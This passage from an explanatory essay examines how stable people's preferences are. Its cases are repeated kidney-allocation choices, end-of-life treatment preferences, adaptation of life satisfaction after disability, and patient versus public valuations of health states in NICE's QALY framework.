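If the models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A participant who gave waiting time a lot of weight on Monday and ignored it on Friday would get a low score even if the change didn't affect their answers to any of the six repeated pairs.

The two measures are related. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two sessions can produce different models even if the person's rule never changed, and a few careless answers make this more likely. People with low response stability also tended to have low model stability (the correlation was 0.65). When the researchers split participants at the median on each measure, 147 people were in the stable half on both and 153 were in the unstable half on both. Another 49 had stable responses but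 unstable models, and 55 had the reverse.

### Noise, simplification and second thoughts

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because participants changed their answers more on pairs that were difficult for them, when they took more features into account, and when they took longer to decide. The first of these findings doesn't rule out noise. In the standard model of paired choices, which the researchers themselves use to measure difficulty, each patient gets a score, and the gap between the scores determines the odds:

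ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = A's score − B's score

A participant picks A about 95% of the time when the gap is 3 and about 75% of the time when it is 1.1. Someone who applied the same weights in every session, with the same amount of random variation, would therefore depart from their usual answer about 5% of the time in the clear case and 25% in the close one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can express a real but weak preference.

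The timing gives better evidence that some people changed their rule. Noise alone should make two sessions disagree equally whether they are two days apart or eight, but agreement between a participant's models fell as the gap grew (a weak correlation of −0.12). When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable participants also increased with time in three cases out of four.

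Over the sessions, participants who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Suppose a participant starts by weighing children, drinking and life expectancy, and by the fifth session considers only life expectancy. Her choices alone would not show why. She may be tired and want to finish, she may have concluded between sessions that a parent's life is not worth more than anyone else's, or she may have constructed her preference as she went along.

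The least stable participants kept using many features and changing the weights they gave them. They also answered faster than participants whose answers changed but whose models held steady. This suggests they thought less, though they may have been judging each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues concede that even repeated choices rarely show why a particular person changed, because a choice doesn't include the reason for it.

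The instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. With GPT-2, an early language model trained on all participants' answers together, the difference was 5 points, but only because it was less accurate for everyone. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person chooses A seven times out of ten, the best prediction is always "A", and it will be wrong three times out of ten.

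### What to do with a changed answer

If a participant's changes are noise, a designer should pool all her answers, because random slips tend to cancel out. Pooling is a mistake if she changed her mind for a reason. Someone who decides halfway through that criminal records shouldn't count would end up with a rule that gives them some weight, which she never believed in. In that case the designer should use only her latest answers, or at least give them more weight, and methods for doing this exist. But if her answers changed because she was tired by the fifth session, the latest ones are the least reliable.

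Excluding inconsistent people altogether can change the result a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or discounting non-attitudes, and repeated questions are one way to find them. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from data of the kind used to train AI systems, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. For kidneys, exclusion would also favour people who use simple rules. A participant who always picks the patient with more children, and looks at nothing else, is perfectly stable, and the most stable participants did in fact rely on the fewest features.

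Asking for reasons helps, though people don't always describe their reasoning accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers said they had used more features than their choices reflected, but two other comparisons of what people said with what they did showed no clear difference between the groups.

The most sensible remedy is probably to show people the pairs they answered both ways and ask which answer they stand by. Some will pick one just to look consistent, so "I can't decide" should be an option. An allocation system can handle that answer, for example by giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer.

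Like the £20 for the penguins, these answers are judgements about others, in this case by laypeople about imaginary strangers. People might be clearer about what they prefer when the choice is about themselves.

### Choices about one's own last months

Doctors have studied this because of advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The record is only useful if the person still agrees with it when it is used. Auriemma and colleagues concluded in a 2014 systematic review that such preferences were mostly stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients and reached the opposite conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

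This looks far worse than the 6% to 20% for kidneys, but the figures measure different things. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and patients were interviewed between two and seven times, depending on the study. A patient whose real preference never changes but who gives the wrong answer one time in ten has an 18% chance of showing a change over two interviews and a 52% chance over seven. Murali and colleagues report that the share of unstable patients was about seven percentage points higher with each additional interview. They take this as a sign of how changeable the preferences are, but it may partly reflect the extra chances to record a wrong answer. They also note that a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would understate instability.

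Preferences look more stable when studies compare only two interviews. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, asked 104 patients with about six months or less to live whether they put longer life or comfort first. The patients split almost evenly, and 81% gave the same answer a month later.

Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, used a survey that asked older Americans whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were dying and in severe pain, or dying and severely disabled. About 600 people answered in both 2012 and 2018. On the disability question, 86% gave the same answer both times, and on the pain question 76% did. Although about a quarter of individuals changed their answers on the pain question, the national share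 who wanted treatment despite severe pain barely changed, from 27.4% to 27.0%.

Even those rates of agreement overstate consistency a bit. Most people refuse treatment in both scenarios, so two unrelated sets of answers would match about 60% of the time for pain and 73% for disability. With the same correction for chance that Keswani and colleagues applied to their models, agreement is only about 0.4 for pain and 0.5 for disability.

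How stable preferences appear also depends on how researchers ask about them. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed frail older people in London for six months after an acute illness. Participants rated six goals, such as staying independent or living longer, and named the most important. For five of the six goals, at least 80% of people gave steady ratings, but 82% changed their top choice at least once. These results can be compatible, because someone who cares a great deal about comfort, independence and family may name a different one each time without having changed her mind about any of them.

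### Reasons to change one's mind

Participants in the kidney study learned nothing new about the patients between Monday and Wednesday, whereas a cancer patient may have had a bad scan. Murali and colleagues found that preferences changed along with health, mood and understanding of the prognosis. In Etkind and colleagues' interviews, people whose preferences changed had often become more aware of how ill they were, or had been through another life event. Many of these changes are therefore reasonable responses to new facts, and a patient whose preferences stay the same may sometimes not have understood the news.

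But a change can have a cause without having a good reason. In one study of heart failure in Singapore that Murali and colleagues include, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. *Older patients and intensive care* gives another example, the "hospitalization dip" that Peter Ditto and colleagues observed. Just after a hospital stay, 43% of older patients who had previously wanted life-sustaining treatment refused it, and later their views shifted again. There is a case for trusting the refusal, because they knew better than ever what treatment was like, but they were also weak and perhaps miserable. Research rarely settles such questions. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 39 studies, most of which measured treatment preferences over time with structured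 questions. Only three followed people with open-ended interviews.

If a patient can still decide, her doctors don't need to solve this, because she has a right to refuse treatment today whatever she said last year. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, and rely less on recorded preferences. This is good advice for patients who will be able to take part, but many won't. *Older patients and intensive care* had to exclude about half the hospital patients it screened because cognitive impairment prevented them from understanding the questions.

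For those patients, an old record may be the best evidence available. In Skolarus and colleagues' survey, 86% of people who had refused treatment in the pain scenario refused it again six years later, as did 92% in the disability scenario. The overall figures imply that only about half of those who had wanted treatment still wanted it. A written refusal is therefore a fairly good guide to what a patient still wants, but a written request is a poor one. Mistakes about refusals are harder to correct, though, because doctors can withdraw an unwanted treatment but can't bring back a patient who had changed her mind about refusing it. It is therefore worth asking again while she can still answer.

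## Life satisfaction before and after the onset of disability

Serious illness can change both which treatment a person wants and how she rates her life as a whole. Several countries run large annual surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with their lives, commonly from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). People with serious disabilities often give higher ratings than healthy people imagine they would. The usual explanation is hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness or life satisfaction towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances.

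Researchers disagree about how fully life satisfaction recovers after the onset of disability. Many writers have believed that it recovers completely, largely because of a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners and paralysed accident victims with a control group. The accident victims were significantly less satisfied than the controls. The winners were slightly happier, though Replication Index (2026) notes that this difference could be a fluke. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that these results don't support the claims people often cite the study for, that the winners were no happier than other people and the accident victims no less happy. The samples were also tiny, and nobody had asked the participants before the accident or the win how happy they were.

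### Why researchers follow the same people

The British Household Panel Survey interviewed the same households every year. On its seven-point scale, people who were too disabled to work in every year of the data reported an average life satisfaction of about 4.3, compared with 5.3 for people who were never disabled. These averages come from different groups of people, so the one-point gap may not be the effect of disability.

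But Oswald and Powdthavee also looked at 61 people who became disabled during the survey and stayed disabled. In the two years before onset, their average life satisfaction was only about 4.8. If the long-term disabled people started from the same level, half of the one-point gap existed before they became disabled. This is plausible, because people who become disabled tend to already have lower incomes and less education. Dickson and colleagues (2024), in *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, used 27 years of British data to separate such earlier disadvantages from the effects of disability itself, and found that onset and duration still had significant negative effects.

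In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can compare each person's answers with her own earlier ones. But health often declines for years before someone calls herself disabled, so her "before" rating may already be low, and getting back to it would not be a full recovery. Panels also lose people who die or stop answering.

### None of it, half of it or all of it

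The psychologist Richard Lucas published the best-known panel results in 2007. In German data, he followed 679 people who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before onset and seven years after. In British data, he followed 272 people for about three and a half years before and five years after. Life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, which would be roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points on the British scale. It recovered little afterward. *Adaptation To Disability* (Ta 2019) reports that other researchers later repeated the analysis on a Swiss panel and found similar results.

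The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describes a review in which Lucas found that people adapt to some life events but not fully to others. Most people returned to their earlier level of life satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying, and widowed people mostly recovered after about seven years. But people who divorced, lost their jobs or became disabled did not, on average, return to their earlier level.

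Oswald and Powdthavee analysed the same British and German panels and found that life satisfaction recovered considerably. They focused on people who said they were too sick or disabled to work. They called someone moderately disabled if she could still do housework, climb stairs, dress herself and walk for ten minutes, and severely disabled if she couldn't do one or more of these. In Britain, moderately disabled people regained about half of their lost satisfaction within three years, and severely disabled people about 30%.

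The raw figures are weaker evidence of adaptation. Average life satisfaction among the 61 people fell from 4.8 to about 3.7 in the year of onset and was 4.1 two years later, but this rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Among ten people disabled by an accident, it fell by nearly two points and then regained slightly more than half of that, but this recovery was not statistically significant either. The case for adaptation therefore depends mostly on the statistical models that Oswald and Powdthavee fitted to the whole panel.

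Pagán-Rodríguez (2010), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, also used the German panel and found a full recovery in life satisfaction. He studied men aged 21 to 58 between 1984 and 2006, of whom 479 became disabled. The recovery reportedly took six years or more. It was "full" in that he could no longer detect a significant difference from the men's earlier level, which is weaker than showing that there was none. He had an unbroken run of answers around onset for only about 200 men. The men's satisfaction with their *health* stayed about 1.8 points lower.

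Larger and more recent studies have found the same contrast. Stöckel, van Exel and Brouwer (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed more than 9,000 people in the United Kingdom who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Life satisfaction and self-rated health both dropped sharply at onset, but life satisfaction recovered more. De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2019), in *Can time heal all wounds?*, studied about 5,000 older people (average age 72) in 17 European countries and Israel. Their life satisfaction returned to its earlier level, but their self-rated health did not.

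De Hond and colleagues' participants were mostly less disabled than the people Oswald and Powdthavee studied. De Hond and colleagues counted any new difficulty with tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money as the onset of disability, and the most common difficulty was with work around the house or garden. A full recovery in life satisfaction after such difficulties is compatible with a partial recovery after becoming unable to work.

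### Two answers from the same data

It is harder to explain why Lucas and Oswald and Powdthavee disagree, since they used the same surveys. Oswald and Powdthavee think the reason is probably statistical. Their model estimates how much satisfaction drops when someone is disabled, and then how much that drop changes if she has also been disabled for the previous three years:

loss after three years = initial loss + change due to three earlier years of disability

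For severely disabled people in Britain, this gives −0.60 + 0.19 = −0.41, so they have regained about a third of the life satisfaction they lost. For moderately disabled people, it gives −0.41 + 0.21 = −0.20, so they have regained about half.

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with herself in other years. Oswald and Powdthavee also tried a random-effects model, which also compares different people with each other. In that model, the estimate for the severely disabled goes from −0.96 to −1.06 and the estimate for the moderately disabled from −0.63 to −0.77, so there is no recovery.

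For example, suppose Carol's life satisfaction was 5.3 until she became disabled this year, when it fell to 4.3. Dave's was 4.8, fell to 3.8 when he became disabled three years ago, and is now 4.3. Compared with his own past, Dave has regained half of what he lost. But someone who compares Dave with Carol sees that a long-disabled person is as satisfied as a newly disabled one, and may conclude that time makes no difference.

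The random-effects model mixes both comparisons. It is reliable only if lasting differences between people, such as temperament or poverty, are unrelated to whether they become disabled. De Hond (2017), in *A methodological comparison of the empirical assessment of adaptation to disability*, considers this assumption unrealistic and thinks Oswald and Powdthavee may have the stronger case. Lucas used a multilevel model, which they describe as technically closer to random effects.

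This is probably not the whole explanation. Lucas had ratings from before onset for everyone he followed, and in Germany he had about fourteen years of answers per person. With more years per person, a random-effects estimate depends more on comparing people with themselves and gets closer to the fixed-effects estimate. Oswald and Powdthavee also fitted their own multilevel model to 248 Germans and still found adaptation. They admit they can't be certain why their results differ from Lucas's.

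Another possible reason is that the two teams included different people. Lucas kept only those who stayed disabled for at least three years. Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate of the initial loss also draws on people who were disabled for a year and then got better, so part of the apparent recovery could come from comparing different people. Their results do depend on who is included. When they kept only the British respondents who had answered in every wave, the recovery of the severely disabled rose from about a third to over 60%, and that of the moderately disabled became nearly complete. In Germany, a similar restriction made the recovery smaller.

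### Who recovers

Severity matters in most of these studies. In British data from 2009 to 2018, people with a severe, long-term disability were 0.7 to 1.3 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale from the year of onset until seven years later, with no sign of recovery. Changes in work and income accounted for roughly 35% to 41% of the loss in well-being after onset, so a good part of the harm may come from losing a job rather than directly from the impairment.

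Ta found that mental disability reduced life satisfaction more than physical disability did. People regained between 20% and 80% of the loss after three years or more. However, Ta's main sample contained only people whose satisfaction had fallen at onset, so some recovery was almost inevitable. Ratings vary from year to year, and people selected for an unusually low rating will tend to give a higher one next time, even if they haven't adapted.

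The evidence on age is contradictory. When Ta divided people into three groups by their age at onset, only the youngest showed any recovery. But among 4,372 people in the German panel who became disabled, life satisfaction fell less and recovered more in those aged 40 to 64 than in younger or older people. And de Hond and colleagues' respondents, who were older still, recovered fully. The studies define disability differently, so it would be unwise to predict much from someone's age.

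Personality may be a better guide to how well people adapt. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (Boyce and Wood, 2011) used personality scores for 11,680 people, 307 of whom became disabled over the next four years. Four years after onset, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than moderately disagreeable ones. This difference is nearly as large as the smallest drop Lucas reported. People answered the personality questions before they became disabled, so disability can't have caused the difference by making some of them disagreeable.

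### When the scale changes

All these studies assume that a person means the same thing by a 7 each time. Scale recalibration is a change in what a person means by a given point on a rating scale. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example from the US National Research Council, in which a woman rates her chronic pain 7 out of 10. After having a kidney stone, which hurts far more, she rates the chronic pain 5, although it hasn't changed.

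The same thing could happen with life satisfaction. Suppose that Ruth and Marta each rate their lives 7 out of 10 before a spinal injury, 4 just after it, and 7 again three years later. Suppose also that each woman's satisfaction, judged by the standard she used before the injury, is a fair measure of her welfare.

| | Before the injury | Year of the injury | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
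| Rating that both women give | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Ruth's satisfaction by her original standard | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Marta's satisfaction by her original standard | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Ruth used to take 10 to mean the best life she could imagine. Now she takes it to mean the best life she could expect with her injury, so she gives a 7 to a life that she would once have given a 4. Her rating has recovered but her welfare hasn't. Marta uses the scale as she always did. She has learned to drive an adapted car, gone back to work and joined a choir, and she is as satisfied as she was before. In both cases:

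change in rating = change in satisfaction + change in scale

The three points split as 0 + 3 for Ruth and 3 + 0 for Marta, and they could split as 1 + 2 for a third woman. The survey records the same numbers for all three women.

It can be hard to tell Ruth from Marta even in conversation. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of interview studies with patients, reports that researchers in ten of its 14 studies thought they had found recalibration. For example, patients compared themselves with people in worse health or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But someone who expects less may really become more content, in which case both her standard and her satisfaction have changed.

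Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, shows that recalibration can also hide an improvement. New Zealand allocates some visas to Tongans by lottery. Steven Stillman and colleagues asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners had moved to New Zealand and typically had much higher real incomes, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a position three quarters of a step lower on average. They thought they had moved up, but they were now judging their position by a different standard.

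A disabled person who meets wheelchair users with interesting jobs might similarly realise how much better her life could be, and keep rating it 4 as it improves. So recalibration could make Lucas's estimate of recovery too low, as well as Oswald and Powdthavee's too high.

It is unclear how common this is. For two years, the British panel also asked people whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier, and Fabian reports a correlation of only 0.22 between their answers and the ratings. Many researchers attribute the weak correlation to bad memory. Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make forgetting an unlikely explanation, and the results still suggested that people can think their lives are getting better while giving the same rating.

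Some evidence points the other way. In *Are they really that happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) asked people with and without lung disease or diabetes to judge the quality of life with various conditions. Patients rated their own condition higher than non-patients did, and also ranked it higher among the other conditions. Recalibration can't explain the difference in rankings, because a ranking has no points whose meaning could shift. However, the study doesn't show whether these patients were as satisfied as before they fell ill, which is the question in the panel studies. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* also cites other work by Lacey and colleagues that did find recalibration when patients rated their health by marking a point on a line.

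Oswald and Powdthavee offer two replies. The first is that long-disabled people remain less satisfied than they were before, which seems inconsistent with a fundamental change in how they use the scale. But a partial change would be enough to produce a partial recovery. The second is that disabled people also recover on a questionnaire about psychological distress. This is better evidence, but the questionnaire's standard answers compare people's current state with their usual one, so someone who has slept badly for two years can truthfully answer "no more than usual".

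Oswald and Powdthavee suggest that courts could take adaptation into account when compensating people for injuries, which would generally mean paying them less. That might be reasonable for Marta, but it would underpay Ruth. The loss is hard to price in any case. Income has so little effect on satisfaction in their fixed-effects model that, taken literally, the model implies a severely disabled person would need hundreds of billions of times her income to offset her loss of satisfaction after three years. They gave no compensation figures in the article because they could not properly isolate the effect of income.

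### The average and the person

On average, life satisfaction drops when people become disabled, and most of these studies find that it partly recovers. Full recovery seems more likely when the disability is mild, and the evidence is against it when the disability is severe.

When the average recovery is 50%, a typical person may still regain more or less than half of the satisfaction she lost. If ten people each lose two points, the average recovery is 50% whether all ten regain one point or five regain both points and the others regain nothing. Boyce and Wood's results suggest that people do differ a good deal in how much they recover.

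One person's own ratings don't solve the problem, because individual ratings are noisy. Fabian cites research in which people answered the same life-satisfaction questions twice, between a day and two weeks apart, and their answers correlated at only 0.5 to 0.7. A woman who said 7 before her injury and says 6 now may have lost nothing, or may have lost a lot and changed how she uses the scale. We also don't know what she would have said without the injury, since her marriage might have broken up anyway, or she might have been promoted.

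Even with a perfect measure of satisfaction, philosophers would disagree about welfare. Suppose Marta was a keen mountaineer before she lost mobility, and now gets just as much pleasure from her choir. A mental-state theory implies that she is no worse off. An objective-list theory that includes mobility implies that she is worse off, even if she disagrees, unless the choir has given her something of equal value. She might reasonably reply that she, unlike the theorists, has lived both lives. Philosophers disagree about how much that should count.

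## Health states valued by patients and by the public

Health services have to compare treatments even though philosophers haven't settled how much a disabled person's own view of her life should count. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. To compare treatments, it needs to know how bad different health problems are. Patients report how well they can walk and how much pain they have. Members of the public, many of whom have never had such problems, then judge how bad those problems are.

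### From ten years to a price

The usual way of asking the public is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state, such as moderate pain with some difficulty washing, and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years or in full health for a shorter time. If she prefers nine years of full health, the interviewer offers eight, and so on until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven years:

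score = years in full health ÷ years in the state = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative scores.

NICE prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version offers five answers to each question, so it can describe 3,125 health states, too many for anyone to value one by one. Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video call, for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Each person valued ten states, and a statistical model estimated scores for the rest. Economists call this list of scores a value set.

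A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its score. If an arthritis drug raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, the patient gains 2 QALYs. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that NICE committees divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides. If the drug costs £50,000 more than the patient's current treatment, each extra QALY costs £25,000. Since April 2026, NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so this drug has a good chance of being recommended.

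Suppose instead that NICE had asked arthritis patients to value the same two states, and they had said 0.75 and 0.85. The gain would be 1 QALY, at a cost of £50,000, and NICE would probably reject the drug, even though it does just as much for the patient's joints.

### Small gaps, and some in reverse

Bray, Edwards and Schneider (2024), in *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D*, produced two value sets for a questionnaire about life with limited mobility. One came from 504 members of the public and the other from people with impaired mobility. They report 368 people in the second group, but their percentages imply about 250. Respondents used sliders, rather than the time trade-off, to show how much each of seven problems, such as pain or loss of independence, would harm their lives. They then rated the worst possible state against being dead.

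Averaged across all the states the questionnaire can describe, the mobility-impaired group's scores were 0.039 higher than the public's. Over ten years, that difference equals a little under five months of full health. The gap was 0.073 in the 25 worst states and close to zero in the mildest. A complete cure for someone in the worst state would therefore gain 0.87 QALYs a year on the public's values and 0.80 on the mobility-impaired group's. But both groups gave pain the most weight, and most people in both would rather live in the worst state than be dead (66% of the public and 72% of the mobility-impaired group).

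*Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with the time trade-off. The researchers asked 70 members of the public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors to value ten descriptions of life with a small thyroid cancer, some with complications such as nerve damage. The survivors gave all ten higher scores. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the average difference was 0.044, which means that the public would give up about five more months out of ten years than survivors would to avoid the cancer. The researchers planned to recruit 94 people per group but stopped early because the difference was already statistically significant. Stopping for that reason makes a chance result more likely.

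Other studies have had different results. Carlisle and colleagues cite work from Quebec in which patients with breast or colorectal cancer gave lower scores than the public to the same general health states, and the gap was wider for worse states. They also cite a review of breast cancer studies that found patients gave higher scores than the public. A 2010 meta-analysis of 30 studies found that patients gave higher time trade-off scores when they valued their own health, but not when they valued hypothetical descriptions.

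Even the result about one's own health isn't universal. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* (Cameron, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) reports how 51 people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, valued their current health. Their average was 0.82, and scoring their EQ-5D answers with public values gave an average of 0.81. But the two scores often differed a lot for an individual patient (their agreement was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect), so the similar averages are weak evidence that the public's values suit any particular patient.

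Whether patients or the public value a health state more highly may depend on the illness. In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) cites evidence that people with depression value their own state lower than the public does, so it would be wrong to assume that healthy people always exaggerate how bad an illness is.

### Why imagined lives look worse

One explanation is that healthy people don't foresee how much they would adapt. If so, the gap should be largest for conditions that people get used to and should vanish or reverse for those they don't. Depression fits this well. Jølstad reports Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that depression and pain keep drawing people's attention, so that people can't get used to them as they might to a wheelchair. But then the public should also underestimate how bad severe pain is. In the mobility study, it deducted more for extreme pain than disabled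 respondents did (0.160 against 0.139). Either adaptation isn't the whole explanation or few of the disabled respondents had lived with extreme pain.

People may also judge a health state by the moment they enter it. Someone might score the first year after losing a leg at 0.3 and each of the next nine at 0.85. The ten years should then average about 0.8, but if he thinks mainly about the accident and the hospital, he may score the whole decade as if it would be like the first year. Bray and colleagues suggest both this and adaptation as explanations of the gap they found. Their survey didn't distinguish the two, which would be hard to do without asking people about the first year and the later years separately.

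A simpler possible explanation is that the public doesn't know what daily life with a health problem is like. Under the older British value set, anyone who chose the worst mobility answer could score at most 0.34, no matter what aids they used or how well the rest of their life was going. Yet Bray and colleagues cite studies in which many people with suitable aids did not think limited mobility greatly affected their quality of life.

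Respondents who are not ill themselves still know something about illness. For *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)* (2026), Waithaka, Kairu and colleagues interviewed 23 people who had just taken part in Kenya's valuation survey. Only one had a chronic illness, but many drew on what they had seen happen to relatives and neighbours. They thought about what an illness would cost the household, whether other people would still respect someone who couldn't work, and how a person would get around on the local terrain. Someone who has watched a neighbour struggle with these things may know more about immobility in their own village than a wheelchair user in London does.

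In the thyroid study, lack of first-hand experience can't easily explain the whole gap between survivors and the public. Of the survivors whose records the researchers could check, 83% had had their entire thyroid removed. Yet survivors also gave higher scores than the public to options few of them had experienced, such as leaving the cancer in place and monitoring it. Perhaps having had one cancer makes other cancers less frightening too.

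Finally, the patients may have changed how they answer. Someone who has been ill for years may have forgotten what full health is like, and so see less reason to give up time for it. A similar problem, scale recalibration, makes life-satisfaction ratings hard to interpret. The time trade-off is less vulnerable because people answer in years, and a year is the same length for everyone. Cameron and colleagues also specified that the best possible health meant having no cystic fibrosis and taking no medicines. The mobility study is more vulnerable to this problem because it used a slider, which has no unit that is the same for everyone.

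Answers given in years can also reflect concern for other people. One of the cystic fibrosis patients said they would always choose the longest life "no matter how hard it gets", to stay with their family. A parent who refuses to give up a single day gets a score of 1, as if the illness did no harm. Like the woman who gave away her sandwich, this parent has a sensible preference that is poor evidence of their own welfare. In that study, seven of the 51 participants mentioned having someone to live for, and four of the seven gave every description the same score.

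### A cure or a longer life

Patients' higher scores might seem to be better for disabled people, since they imply that disabled lives are going well. But a higher score also leaves less for a treatment to improve. Take a disability that lasts ten years, and compare a score of 0.9 with a score of 0.6:

| | Disability scored at 0.9 | Disability scored at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the disability for ten years | 1 QALY | 4 QALYs |
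| Ten more years of life with the disability | 9 QALYs | 6 QALYs |
| Ten more years of life in full health | 10 QALYs | 10 QALYs |

At £30,000 per QALY, the health service would pay up to £120,000 for the cure if the score is 0.6, but only £30,000 if it is 0.9. It would pay up to £180,000 to extend the disabled person's life if the score is 0.6, and £270,000 if it is 0.9. No score can raise both amounts, because the two gains always add up to ten:

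10 × (1 − score) + 10 × score = 10

Philosophers call this the QALY trap. Another objection to the low score, known as double jeopardy, is that someone who has had the bad luck to become disabled is then also less likely to get life-saving treatment.

More accurate scores would help with only part of this. If life with the disability is nearly as good as life without it, then a cure achieves little, and a figure of 1 QALY is not unfair. The objection to the low score is different, because even someone who agrees that a disability makes life a good deal worse may think it wrong to give a disabled person lower priority for a heart operation. Rogowski and John (2024) point out in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that many people believe both that preventing a disability is a benefit and that saving a disabled person's life is worth no less than saving anyone else's. The second belief is about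 fairness, and a better measure of welfare wouldn't change it.

A health service could therefore use the 0.6 to value cures but count every added year of life as 1. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent American organisation, publishes a measure of this kind alongside the QALY. This measure removes the double jeopardy, but it values a drug's ten extra years in severe pain the same as another drug's ten pain-free years, although every patient would choose the second drug.

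### The new British scores

Britain offers a recent example of the trap. NICE's older value set relied on interviews from 1993 and a version of the EQ-5D with only three answers to each question. In the new set, the lowest possible score has hardly changed (from −0.594 to −0.567), but most states score higher. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new set and found that scores rose most for the worst states.

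For example, a severe state might go from 0.2 to 0.4 and a mild one from 0.8 to 0.85. Each extra year of life now counts for more, but a drug that moves patients from the severe state to the mild one gains 0.45 a year instead of 0.6. The median results for the 39 decisions follow that pattern:

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
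| Other drugs that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other drugs that don't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group included drugs for migraine, eczema and ulcerative colitis. If one of these had cost £25,000 per QALY, a 58.8% rise would take that figure to nearly £40,000, above even the new threshold. A cancer drug at £38,000 per QALY would fall to about £33,000, below that threshold.

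NICE acknowledged that the new scores could disadvantage people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and other conditions that may count as disabilities in law. It did not expect much harm in practice, partly because most drugs in the last group provide very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down. However, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, reports that the association's own study of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has a financial interest in avoiding price cuts, but the 39 decisions support its claim about which drugs are at risk.

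NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set. It argues that the new scores are closer to what people in Britain value now, which is very likely true because the answers are 30 years more recent. For example, anxiety and depression lower the score more than they did in the 1990s. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model also changed, so it is hard to tell how much the public's preferences changed. A value set for England published in 2018 put the worst state at only −0.285, and NICE rejected it after independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling. The scores are partly a product of the method if technical choices can change the worst state's score this much, as with the survey prices for oil spills.

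### Whose values the agencies use

NICE requires value sets to come from a representative sample of the UK public, using a method in which people choose between options. According to Cameron and colleagues, Canada's drug agency and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review also require public values wherever possible. Bray and colleagues note that guidance in some other countries makes a strong case for patients' values.

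The main argument for using the public's values is that the public pays. A health service is a kind of insurance, and people who might get any illness are well placed to decide what it should cover. A patient who already has one illness, and whose treatment costs her nothing, has a reason to want every drug that offers any benefit. Using the public's values also puts all conditions on one scale, so that NICE can compare a migraine drug with a hip replacement.

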